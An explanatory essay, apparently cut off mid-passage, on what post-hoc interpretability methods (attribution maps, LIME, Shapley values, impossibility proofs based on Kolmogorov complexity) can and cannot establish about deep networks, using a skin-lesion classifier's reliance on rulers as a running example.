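# What post-hoc explanation methods can establish about deep networks that cannot be fully understood

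## Post-hoc explanation and the kinds of claim it makes

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a neural network's behaviour that researchers produce after training, without changing how the network works. Hospitals, lenders and courts use machine learning to help make decisions, and the people affected often want to know what led to a decision. The engineers usually can't tell them. Beisbart (2026) notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems give the outputs they do. Post-hoc methods recover part of the answer from the finished network. How much they recover depends on the kind of question, and a good deal of confusion in the field comes from presenting an answer to one kind of question as an answer to another.

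### What a deep network is

A neural network is a mathematical function. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a probability for each possible diagnosis. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a collection of simple units, called neurons, in a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

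a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and g is a function that can be as simple as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A deep network has many layers of these neurons. A training program sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs with the correct labels on a large set of examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats.

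Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight and redo every multiplication. But an image classifier typically has millions of weights, a large language model has vastly more, and each one's effect depends on the others. Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that no one can grasp that many parameters and calculations at once. A separate difficulty they raise is that a weight is just an adjustable number and doesn't stand for anything in the way that a term in a physicist's equation stands for mass or charge.

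*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gave a strict standard for full understanding, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. By this standard, a model's size matters more than its type. Lipton observed that a very deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Large networks fall far short of the standard, and some kinds of complete explanation have been proven unattainable.

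Some researchers conclude that people should build readable models in the first place, at least where the stakes are high. This is still disputed, but a readable design does not guarantee that an explanation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that gives some words more weight than others. Many people took the attention weights as a direct record of what mattered to the output, until later experiments cast doubt on that.

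The term "post-hoc interpretability" goes back at least to Lipton's paper, which contrasted it with transparency. Transparency concerns how a model works, while a post-hoc interpretation can be useful without revealing how the model works, much as people explain their own decisions without knowing how their brains produced them. A year later, Montavon and colleagues explicitly defined it as understanding what a given trained model predicts in terms a person can readily interpret, such as the input variables. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) credits both papers with the distinction. Researchers have since extended the term to methods that also study a network's internal activations.

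### Explanations of what, and how good

A local explanation explains why a network called a particular photograph melanoma, while a global explanation describes what the network responds to in general when it calls photographs melanoma. A local explanation can be accurate for one photograph and its near neighbours but wrong everywhere else.

The methods also differ in what they produce. An attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. For images, people usually draw the scores as a heat map. Other methods start from a concept, a property a person can name, such as "striped". One of these is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect the concept from the network's activations. A counterfactual input is an input changed to see whether and how the output changes. If people barely notice the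 change to the input but the output still changes, the changed input is an adversarial example. Researchers can also divide the data into slices, groups of examples that share a describable property, and measure the network's performance on each.

Any of these can seem right but be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. They illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights words in a text. When the network's answer is correct, the system highlights random content words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users trust the network more when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet the highlights are random, so they don't show which words the network used. Jacovi and Goldberg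 suggest that a judge who relied on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending forecast would be worse off than one who had no explanation.

Asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot show that it is faithful to how the network works, because they don't already know how it works. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

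Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a critic can always find one. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and region of inputs. That seems right, and it matters here because the most faithful account of a network is a complete copy of it, which nobody can follow.

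### A classifier that may rely on rulers

Dermatologists often photograph a lesion beside a small ruler to record its size, especially when they suspect cancer. Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist, helped develop a network that was trained on nearly 130,000 images and classified skin cancers about as well as 21 board-certified dermatologists. In Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, Novoa said that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer if the image contained a ruler, because lesions photographed with rulers in the team's dataset were more often malignant.

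A ruler in this setting would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that rulers are still a recurring artefact in HAM10000, a collection of skin-microscope images. The attribution method it uses, GradCAM++, responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges and so keeps highlighting the ruler. A bright patch over the ruler in a heat map could therefore reflect the network's use of the ruler, the method's response to edges, or both.

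### Four kinds of claim

The claim that a skin-lesion classifier "uses rulers" could mean several things, some stronger than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers state whether each finding is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods produced apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

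| Kind of claim | Question it answers | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What does the network do on these data? | Its outputs on those data |
| Predictive | What will it do on new data? | Its outputs on fresh data from the population the claim covers |
| Causal | What changes its output? | Interventions, with everything else held fixed |
| Mechanistic | How does it compute the output? | Interventions on internal parts, and grounds for rejecting rival mechanisms |

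To intervene is to set an input property or an internal activation to a chosen value and record the effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims in a similar way, using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability researchers often describe associations in causal language.

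One **descriptive** claim is that, on a given set of photographs, the network calls cancer more often when there is a ruler. To check this, a researcher only has to run the network and count. But the claim can be true of a network that doesn't use rulers, if rulers are more common in the cancerous images. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a very rough count for one skin-cancer dataset, in which some sort of measure appears in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. In a set of 100 images of each kind with those proportions, a perfect classifier that ignored rulers would call cancer in 13 of the 18 images with a ruler (72%) and 87 of the 182 without one (48%).

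**Predictive.** Suppose a new clinic photographs every lesion, harmless or not, beside a ruler. A network that ignores rulers should do as well as before, while one that relies on them as a sign of malignancy should raise many false alarms. The old data may be consistent with either possibility, so testing a claim about the new clinic requires data from a similar setting. Performance can differ greatly between datasets. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) reports the AUC of a network trained on skin-microscope images. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The network reached 0.786 on a benchmark of similar images but only 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, on ordinary clinical photographs from another source.

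The direct test of a causal claim, such as the claim that a ruler in a photograph changes a network's diagnosis, is to add the ruler and change nothing else. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) did this in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, using a commercial network already approved for the market. They digitally added six scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), making one altered set for each bar. Without a bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as benign. With four of the six bars, that figure dropped to between 0% and 43.9%. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly.

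That is good evidence for a causal claim, though a narrower one than "rulers cause false alarms", since two of the bars had no such effect. The experiment also doesn't show where the dependence came from, because the network's training data are proprietary. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei partly addressed this by deliberately training a network to associate rulers with malignancy. They removed benign images with rulers from the training set and duplicated malignant ones, then tested the network on lesions with and without superimposed rulers. Its AUC was 0.999 on the plain images and 0.831 on the same lesions with rulers.

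A causal experiment can also leave the cause unsettled. *CAMEO* cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the experimenters removed the lesion from the image. Something outside the lesion must have carried information about the diagnosis, but rulers, ink marks, hair and the borders of the frame are all candidates. Researchers call a question identifiable when the available evidence singles out one answer. This experiment showed that the classifiers could do without the lesion, but the question of which other features they used was not identifiable from it.

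An example of a **mechanistic** claim is that certain neurons respond to the evenly spaced marks of a scale bar and their activations raise the melanoma score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) identified neuron 403 in a skin-lesion network as encoding the measurement scale bar, and found that the network used it slightly more for "melanoma". To move from this finding toward a mechanism, a researcher could show the network an image with a ruler, set the neuron to the value it takes without one, and see whether the melanoma score falls. If the score doesn't change, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other neurons may be having the same effect. If the score falls, the neuron matters under the conditions of the test, but it may be only one of several routes by which the ruler affects the score.

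A further check at this level is to run the same analysis on a null network, meaning one known to lack the mechanism, for instance because its weights are random. If the method also finds a convincing "ruler neuron" there, the original finding is much weaker evidence for the mechanism.

The four kinds of claim increase roughly in strength, but the order isn't strict. For example, Winkler and colleagues established a causal effect in a study of 130 lesions, but the claim that it will hold for next year's patients is a prediction that needs its own evidence.

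### What counts as partial understanding

Partial understanding of a network, in the sense that matters for all these methods, is the ability to give correct answers to a stated range of questions with a known error rate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts this into mathematics by treating every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network and answers some questions about it. A researcher has to choose which questions count and how often each comes up, what form the surrogate may take, and how to score a wrong answer. The expected error of an explanation e is then

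L(e) = E[ D( q(network), Sₑ(q) ) ]

where q is a question drawn from the chosen range, q(network) is the true answer, Sₑ(q) is the answer the surrogate gives, D measures how far apart they are, and E is the average over questions. If D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, L(e) is simply the share of questions the explanation gets wrong.

A surrogate can be a single sentence, such as "with this scale bar in the picture, the network calls a benign mole malignant". In the results of Winkler and colleagues, this sentence was correct for all 107 moles with the most harmful bar, but wrong for 47 of them (43.9%) with the mildest of the four harmful bars. Zero errors in 107 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the sentence covers only benign moles with that bar. Someone who knows the sentence can predict false alarms quite well without knowing how the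 network computes anything.

Under the framework, people can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but they must declare the choice so that readers can judge it. Narrowing the range of questions does not help to single out one explanation, because more surrogates fit a narrower range. If the questions cover only moles with the most harmful bar, "the bar makes the network call moles malignant" and "the network calls every mole malignant" both score perfectly. Adding the same moles without the bar distinguishes the two explanations, because the network correctly called 94 of those 107 benign.

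## What the impossibility proofs rule out

Nobody can follow a complete copy of a network, so the ideal explanation would be much shorter than the network and still right about everything. Several recent papers prove that such an explanation often can't exist. Their central theorems are sound but rule out less than the papers' titles suggest, and a few of the stronger theorems don't hold as stated.

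### The shortest complete description

To ask whether a shorter account of a network exists, we need a measure of length that doesn't depend on how the network is written down. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function f on every input. A network that answers "benign" to every photograph computes a function with very low complexity, even if the network has a billion weights. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in another.

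No program can calculate K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given file, for every file, as *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains. If an engineer compresses a network's file to a tenth of its size, K is at most about the compressed size, but the engineer has no general way to find out whether a shorter program exists.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the network f. Its "complexity gap theorem" is that if K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g, is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f give different outputs on at least one input. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

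The proof follows almost directly from the definition of K, and it doesn't show on how many inputs the two differ. A classifier for black-and-white images of a million pixels might answer "malignant" whenever more than half the pixels are black, except on one particular image of random static, where it gives the opposite answer. A complete description has to specify the static pixel by pixel, so K(f) is about a million bits. The rule without the exception might take a few hundred bits, and it is wrong on one of the 2^1,000,000 possible images.

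The static example disproves Rao's further claim that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero even if the average covers only some of the possible inputs. If the static image never turns up in a clinic, the short rule makes no errors on the images that do.

The same gap affects the paper's conclusion that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible explanation error at once. The proof measures error at the worst input, so if an explanation disagrees with a yes/no classifier on even one input, it has the maximum error. The theorem rules out a simple explanation that is never wrong, but a regulator could still ask for one that is wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand.

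### Random functions and trained networks

A counting argument gives a much more pessimistic result, but only for typical functions. Twenty binary inputs have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A yes-or-no function can answer each combination either way, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. There are only 2^1001 − 1 programs of at most 1,000 bits, and each computes at most one function. Fewer than one function in 2^1,047,575 can therefore be described by a program that short.

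Allowing explanations to be approximate barely helps. Rao proves that a short explanation of a randomly chosen function will almost always be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. By the same method, even the best 1,000-bit description almost certainly gets no more than about 52% of the answers right. Rao states the one-quarter result for descriptions nearly as long as the full table of 1,048,576 answers. That is too strong, because a table with the right answers for 60% of the inputs and "no" for the rest would be wrong only about 20% of the time. The proof works for descriptions up to about 18% of the full table's length, or 189,000 bits in this example.

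Trained networks can't resemble random functions at realistic input sizes. A random yes/no function of a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image would need a table of 2^784 bits, a number with 237 digits. In contrast, the weights of a network with 100 million 16-bit weights take up 1.6 billion bits, and together with the short program that runs the network, they describe it completely. Every network that fits on a disk is therefore among the tiny minority of functions that have comparatively short descriptions.

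*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studied a network with 7 binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, which can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions of those inputs. With random weights, the network computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes this bias as exponential, measuring simplicity by how well a standard compression method shrinks the function's table of outputs. Evidence from tiny networks on binary data doesn't establish much about a large language model, but it counts against using random functions as a guide to what networks compute.

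A network's description can be far shorter than a random function's and still be much too long to read. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could retain it only by memorising it. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated only about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 from earlier work. At these rates, a network with a billion parameters could hold between 0.8 billion and 4 billion bits.

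Suzuki and Wang calculate in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) that a person reading English nonstop at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits in a year. At that rate, reading a complete description of a billion-parameter network that has stored as much random data as it can hold would take between ten weeks and a year, and networks of that size are now small. A network trained on ordinary text may have a shorter description, but nobody knows how much shorter.

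### Smooth functions and small neighbourhoods

Many networks have outputs that change gradually as the input changes. A function is called L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r. Rao shows how to describe any such function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, to within an error δ. The method divides the input space into a grid of cubes, with m along each side, and records the function's value at the centre of each cube. The error is at most L√d/(2m), so m = L√d/(2δ), rounded up, is enough, and the description needs one number for each of the mᵈ cubes.

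With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the table has 64 cubes for two inputs and about 1.1 trillion for ten. A table of that size is always enough, but some smooth functions have much shorter descriptions. The average of a thousand inputs, for example, can be described in one line.

Rao's second theorem, presented as confirmation that the exponential growth is unavoidable, actually requires a description of only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits when rearranged. That is 33 bits for the ten-input example, and it grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Even this bound can't hold for every smooth function, since a constant function is smooth and needs fewer bits. A counting argument does show that some smooth functions need exponentially long descriptions, as Rao suggests. If the ten-dimensional space is divided into four cubes along each side, and each cube is given either a small bump or a small dip, there are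 4^10 = 1,048,576 independent choices. An explanation accurate to within 0.1 would have to get all of them right, so most of these functions need about a million bits.

A real network may be easier to describe because real data don't fill the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels look like static and never appear in a dermatologist's photographs. Rao shows that if data points with 1,000 measurements each lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent in the length of the description is 10 instead of 1,000.

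Local explanations can be even simpler. In the example with bumps and dips, once the general pattern is known, describing the function inside one cube takes one bit, while describing it everywhere takes a million bits. A local explanation never has to be longer than a global one of the same accuracy, because the global one also applies locally.

Rao's theorem on local explanations puts their length at roughly the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood, so even fairly large neighbourhoods would have short explanations. The proof is sound for a radius up to δ/L, because the output can't change by more than δ within that distance and one number describes it well enough. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the region into cells and assumes that a short program can return the right value for each cell without storing the values, but Rao doesn't justify this assumption.

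Where the theorem holds, the explanation it guarantees isn't very informative. "For images this close to this one, the malignancy score is about 0.9" is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the ruler affects the score. The radius may also be tiny. Adversarial examples show that a barely visible change can flip a network's answer, which requires a very large L.

### Suzuki and Wang's four-way conflict

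Rao's theorems concern a network on its own, without asking how well it does its job. Suzuki and Wang bring in performance. They argue that four things can't all be true together: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of "interpretable", so they use shortness as a stand-in. A very long explanation isn't interpretable whatever it contains, so proving that no short one exists is enough. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

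E[ −log₂ Q(Y|X) ] + E[ ℓ(X) ] ≥ E[ C(Y|X) ]

X is an input, Y is the correct output for X, and E is the average over the cases that arise in the environment.

- Q(Y|X) is the probability that the system gives to the right output. Its inverse is called the perplexity, and −log₂ Q is the logarithm of the perplexity in bits. This is 0 if the system is certain of the right output and 1 if it gives it a probability of one half, so lower is better.
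- ℓ(X) is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the system does with X. That means a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.
- C(Y|X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces Y when it is given X.

The small terms are twice the logarithm of the explanation's length, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the system or the data.

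The proof constructs a program that produces Y from X. The explanation gives a probability for every output, and these probabilities determine a code in which likely outputs get short codes. The code for Y is about −log₂ Q(Y|X) bits long, where Q(Y|X) is the probability the explanation gives Y. The explanation, the code for Y and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces Y from X, so their combined length can't be less than C(Y|X), the length of the shortest such program. The argument also covers a global explanation of the system, since such an explanation can be applied to any particular X.

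For a yes/no classifier, the inequality sets practically no minimum length for an explanation of a single decision. If the classifier labels skin lesions, a program that prints "malignant" needs one bit to choose the answer and a fixed number of bits to print it. C(Y|X) is therefore never more than a small constant, however many weights the network has, and the inequality allows even an explanation of length zero.

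The inequality can require longer explanations for longer outputs, but never explanations appreciably longer than the outputs themselves, because a program can always just print Y. For a page of text, it requires at most about a page of explanation, which a person can read. For example, a reply of 1,000 characters takes 7,000 bits to store at 7 bits per character. If no program could shorten it and the system's log perplexity for it was 1,000 bits, the explanation would need at least 6,000 bits, or about 860 characters.

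The inequality requires long explanations when it is applied to many outputs at once. For example, a system that correctly gives the birth dates of a million people born in the same century can be treated as taking the full list of names as one input and returning the list of dates as one output. Each date takes about 15 bits, so if the dates follow no pattern, a completely faithful explanation of the system must contain about 15 million bits, or more than two million characters. The explanation has to be this long because it has to include the dates, but most people would still learn what they wanted to know from the statement that the system has memorised the register.

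In general, the minimum explanation length implied by the inequality depends on how far C(Y|X) exceeds the log perplexity. The lowest expected log perplexity any system can reach is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outputs are on average. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if C(Y|X) were no larger than the entropy on average, the inequality would imply nothing about the length of the explanation. They reply that the gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the output is always the same string of random characters, the entropy is zero because the output is perfectly predictable, but the shortest program that prints the string is as long as the string.

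*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* discusses the same kind of example and points out that the output distribution must also be complex, since it contains the string. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states that, for a computable distribution P, the expected complexity lies between the entropy and the entropy plus K(P), up to a constant. So, up to small terms, the inequality can't require an explanation longer than the shortest description of the environment.

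How much the result matters in practice depends on whether the environment of a large language model has a short description. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it doesn't, citing the long history of text generation methods that performed poorly until large models arrived. They accept that no calculation could confirm this. Their hypothesis also seems likely on common-sense grounds, given how many unrelated facts a good chatbot has to know.

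### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a different argument in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. If a set of human-readable rules completely described a large language model, those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that whatever makes language models better must lie in the part that rules can't capture.

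The weak step is the appeal to expert systems. Their history shows only that the rules people managed to write by hand were weaker than today's models, not that every possible set of rules is. A network's weights and arithmetic are themselves a set of explicit rules, and they match the network's performance exactly because they are the network. Nobody can follow those rules, but the argument then depends on the claim that no set of rules short enough to follow could do as well, and the failure of expert systems gives no reason to believe that claim.

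Networks run on digital computers, which store every weight and activation as a finite string of bits, so a discrete description that loses nothing already exists. The problem with this description is its length, but its existence counts against Cheng's further argument that translating a continuous network into discrete rules must lose something essential.

Even if no readable account of a whole model were possible, some of its valuable capabilities might still be explainable. For example, the model might sort a list by a method that people could describe completely. Cheng accepts that local and approximate findings about a network's internal parts have scientific and safety value, and objects only to the pursuit of a complete explanation.

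### What survives the proofs

Suzuki and Wang similarly conclude that, in practice, people should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application, because they usually can't simplify the environment, don't want a worse system and need explanations short enough to read. However, if a simpler surrogate performs well enough to replace the network, its explanation can be completely faithful, because the surrogate is then the system being explained.

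Their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave limits on partly faithful ones to future work. Nothing in it conflicts with an explanation that covers one neighbourhood of inputs, or has a small error rate, or answers only certain questions. The rule drawn from the experiment by Winkler and colleagues, that one particular scale bar makes the network call benign moles malignant, has all three restrictions. (Separate theorems limit what feature scores can show, and philosophers dispute whether an inexact explanation gives understanding.)

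For explanations like these, it is useful to ask how quickly the error falls as the explanation gets longer. Information theorists study the same trade-off in lossy compression, where a smaller file means a less accurate picture. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi measured it for individual pieces of data, using ordinary compression software to approximate Kolmogorov complexity. For a network, one could plot the error of the best explanation found at each length. A steep early drop would mean that a short explanation could remove much of the error, even if the curve reached zero only at billions of bits.

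There is some theoretical reason to hope for this. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies how well small decision trees, which ask a series of simple questions, can approximate a yes/no function. It proves that if even a slightly nontrivial bound on the required tree depth exists, then trees of some fixed depth are enough for any required accuracy and any distribution of inputs. The proof does not establish whether a given trained network meets this condition.

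A short explanation may also be hard to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) criticises Kolmogorov complexity for assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but someone with limited time who sees only its output can't tell it from noise. Similarly, a few lines of code might reproduce a network's behaviour without helping anyone predict it.

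Finding a short explanation can be hard too. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) examines "sufficient reasons", which are sets of input features that, when held fixed, keep the network's answer the same with at least a chosen probability. For a single prediction of a neural network, finding such a set with no unnecessary features is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. An efficient method does exist for the network's behaviour averaged over a fixed dataset. It starts with all the features and keeps removing the one that matters least, until removing any other would take the probability below the chosen level. This works because fixing an extra feature never lowers the average probability, although it can lower the probability for a single prediction. An explanation of a single prediction can be harder to find than one of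 the average behaviour, even when it is shorter.

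## Scoring input features

Feature scores are short enough for anyone to read, so the proofs about the length of explanations are not an objection to them. But people easily misunderstand which question the scores answer. A feature's contribution to an output has several reasonable definitions. Gradients, local surrogates and Shapley values each use a different one, so they can give the same feature different scores even when every calculation is correct.

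### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to draw heat maps for image classifiers. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

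S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

S is the network's score for a class, such as "melanoma", I is the list of pixel values, and each entry in w is the slope of the score as one of those values changes. A single backward pass computes all the slopes. A colour pixel has a slope for each of its three colour channels, and the map shows the largest absolute value. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted the bright pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most.

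A slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the image. Suppose a ruler has already pushed the melanoma score to its maximum. Making the ruler slightly fainter leaves the score at the maximum, so the ruler's pixels have a gradient of zero, even if erasing the ruler would change the diagnosis. (Researchers also run saliency maps on networks with random weights, to check that the maps depend on what a network has learned.)

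### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", tries larger changes and needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as super-pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
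3. Run the network on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present, using only a few patches.

The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. Apart from the restriction to a few patches, the fitting procedure chooses them to minimise

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )², where g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + wₘz′ₘ

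Each z′ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which patches a copy keeps, z is that copy, f is the network, and g is the linear surrogate. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. They then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that they couldn't have detected from its accuracy alone.

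They also described two ways the method can fail. If the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. And if a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason, because the tone covers the whole image. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate matches the network on the altered copies and showing users the result.

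### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores. They asked which scores of this form have three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores, added to a starting value, equal the network's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent gets a score of zero.
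- **Consistency:** if the network changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

Only one formula has all three. It comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a team's earnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the network's output when it has only the features in S. The formula gives the change in output when feature i is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

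The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so programs usually sample some of them. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the scores from the sampled sets with a weighted linear regression, much like LIME but with different weights. Most networks also can't run with features missing. To compute their scores, which they call SHAP values, Lundberg and Lee fill the gaps with values from a dataset and average the outputs. Strictly, the filled-in values should be ones that plausibly occur alongside the features in S, but the usual software ignores correlations between features and can create combinations that never occur in reality.

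People sometimes cite the uniqueness theorem as a reason to prefer SHAP. The theorem shows that no other additive method has the three properties, but it does not establish whether those properties help with a particular question.

### When either of two features is enough

Suppose a network outputs 1, for "melanoma", if a photograph contains a ruler, an ink mark or both, and 0 otherwise. Its input is a photograph that contains both.

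Removing either the ruler or the ink mark alone leaves the output at 1, because the other feature is enough to keep it there. Scoring each feature by the effect of removing it therefore gives both a score of 0.

To compute the Shapley values, we start with neither feature and an output of 0. If we add the ruler first, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ruler's contribution is 1. If we add it second, the output is already 1, so its contribution is 0. The ruler's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 1/2, and the same calculation gives 1/2 for the ink mark.

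Both pairs of numbers are correct. The zeros mean that removing either feature alone would not change the output. The halves are each feature's share of the rise from 0 to 1, averaged over the orders in which the features could be added. It would be wrong to conclude from the zeros that the network ignores rulers, or from the halves that removing the ruler would halve the output.

A gradient agrees with the removal test if the network's output is the smaller of 1 and r + m, where r and m are the strengths of the ruler and the ink mark. At r = m = 1 the sum is 2, so a small change to either strength does not affect the output. LIME's scores depend on σ. If LIME uses each of the four possible versions of the photograph once, and each missing feature multiplies a version's weight by q, both scores are q/(1 + q). This is 1/2 when all versions count equally, 1/5 when q is 1/4, and close to 0 when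 only the nearest versions count.

Shapley values also can't distinguish this network from some very different ones:

| Network | Output with both | Output with one | Output with neither | Effect of removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each feature adds a half | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both features are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

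The Shapley column is the same throughout because the two scores must add up to 1 and the features play identical roles.

The scores of 1/2 also depend on the starting point. Suppose SHAP fills in missing features from a dataset in which half the photographs have a ruler and, independently, half have an ink mark. The starting value is then the average output, 3/4. Adding the ruler first raises the output by 1/4, and adding it second doesn't change it. The same holds for the ink mark, so each feature in the same photograph now scores 1/8, the average of the two changes.

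### When scores do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of ambiguity is general. Their main theorem has three conditions.

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], which is the output for the input in question minus the average output over a chosen set of baseline inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
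- **A rich class of models:** as far as the user knows, the model could behave in either of the ways under comparison near x and continue in straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood of x. SHAP is complete and linear. So is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved:

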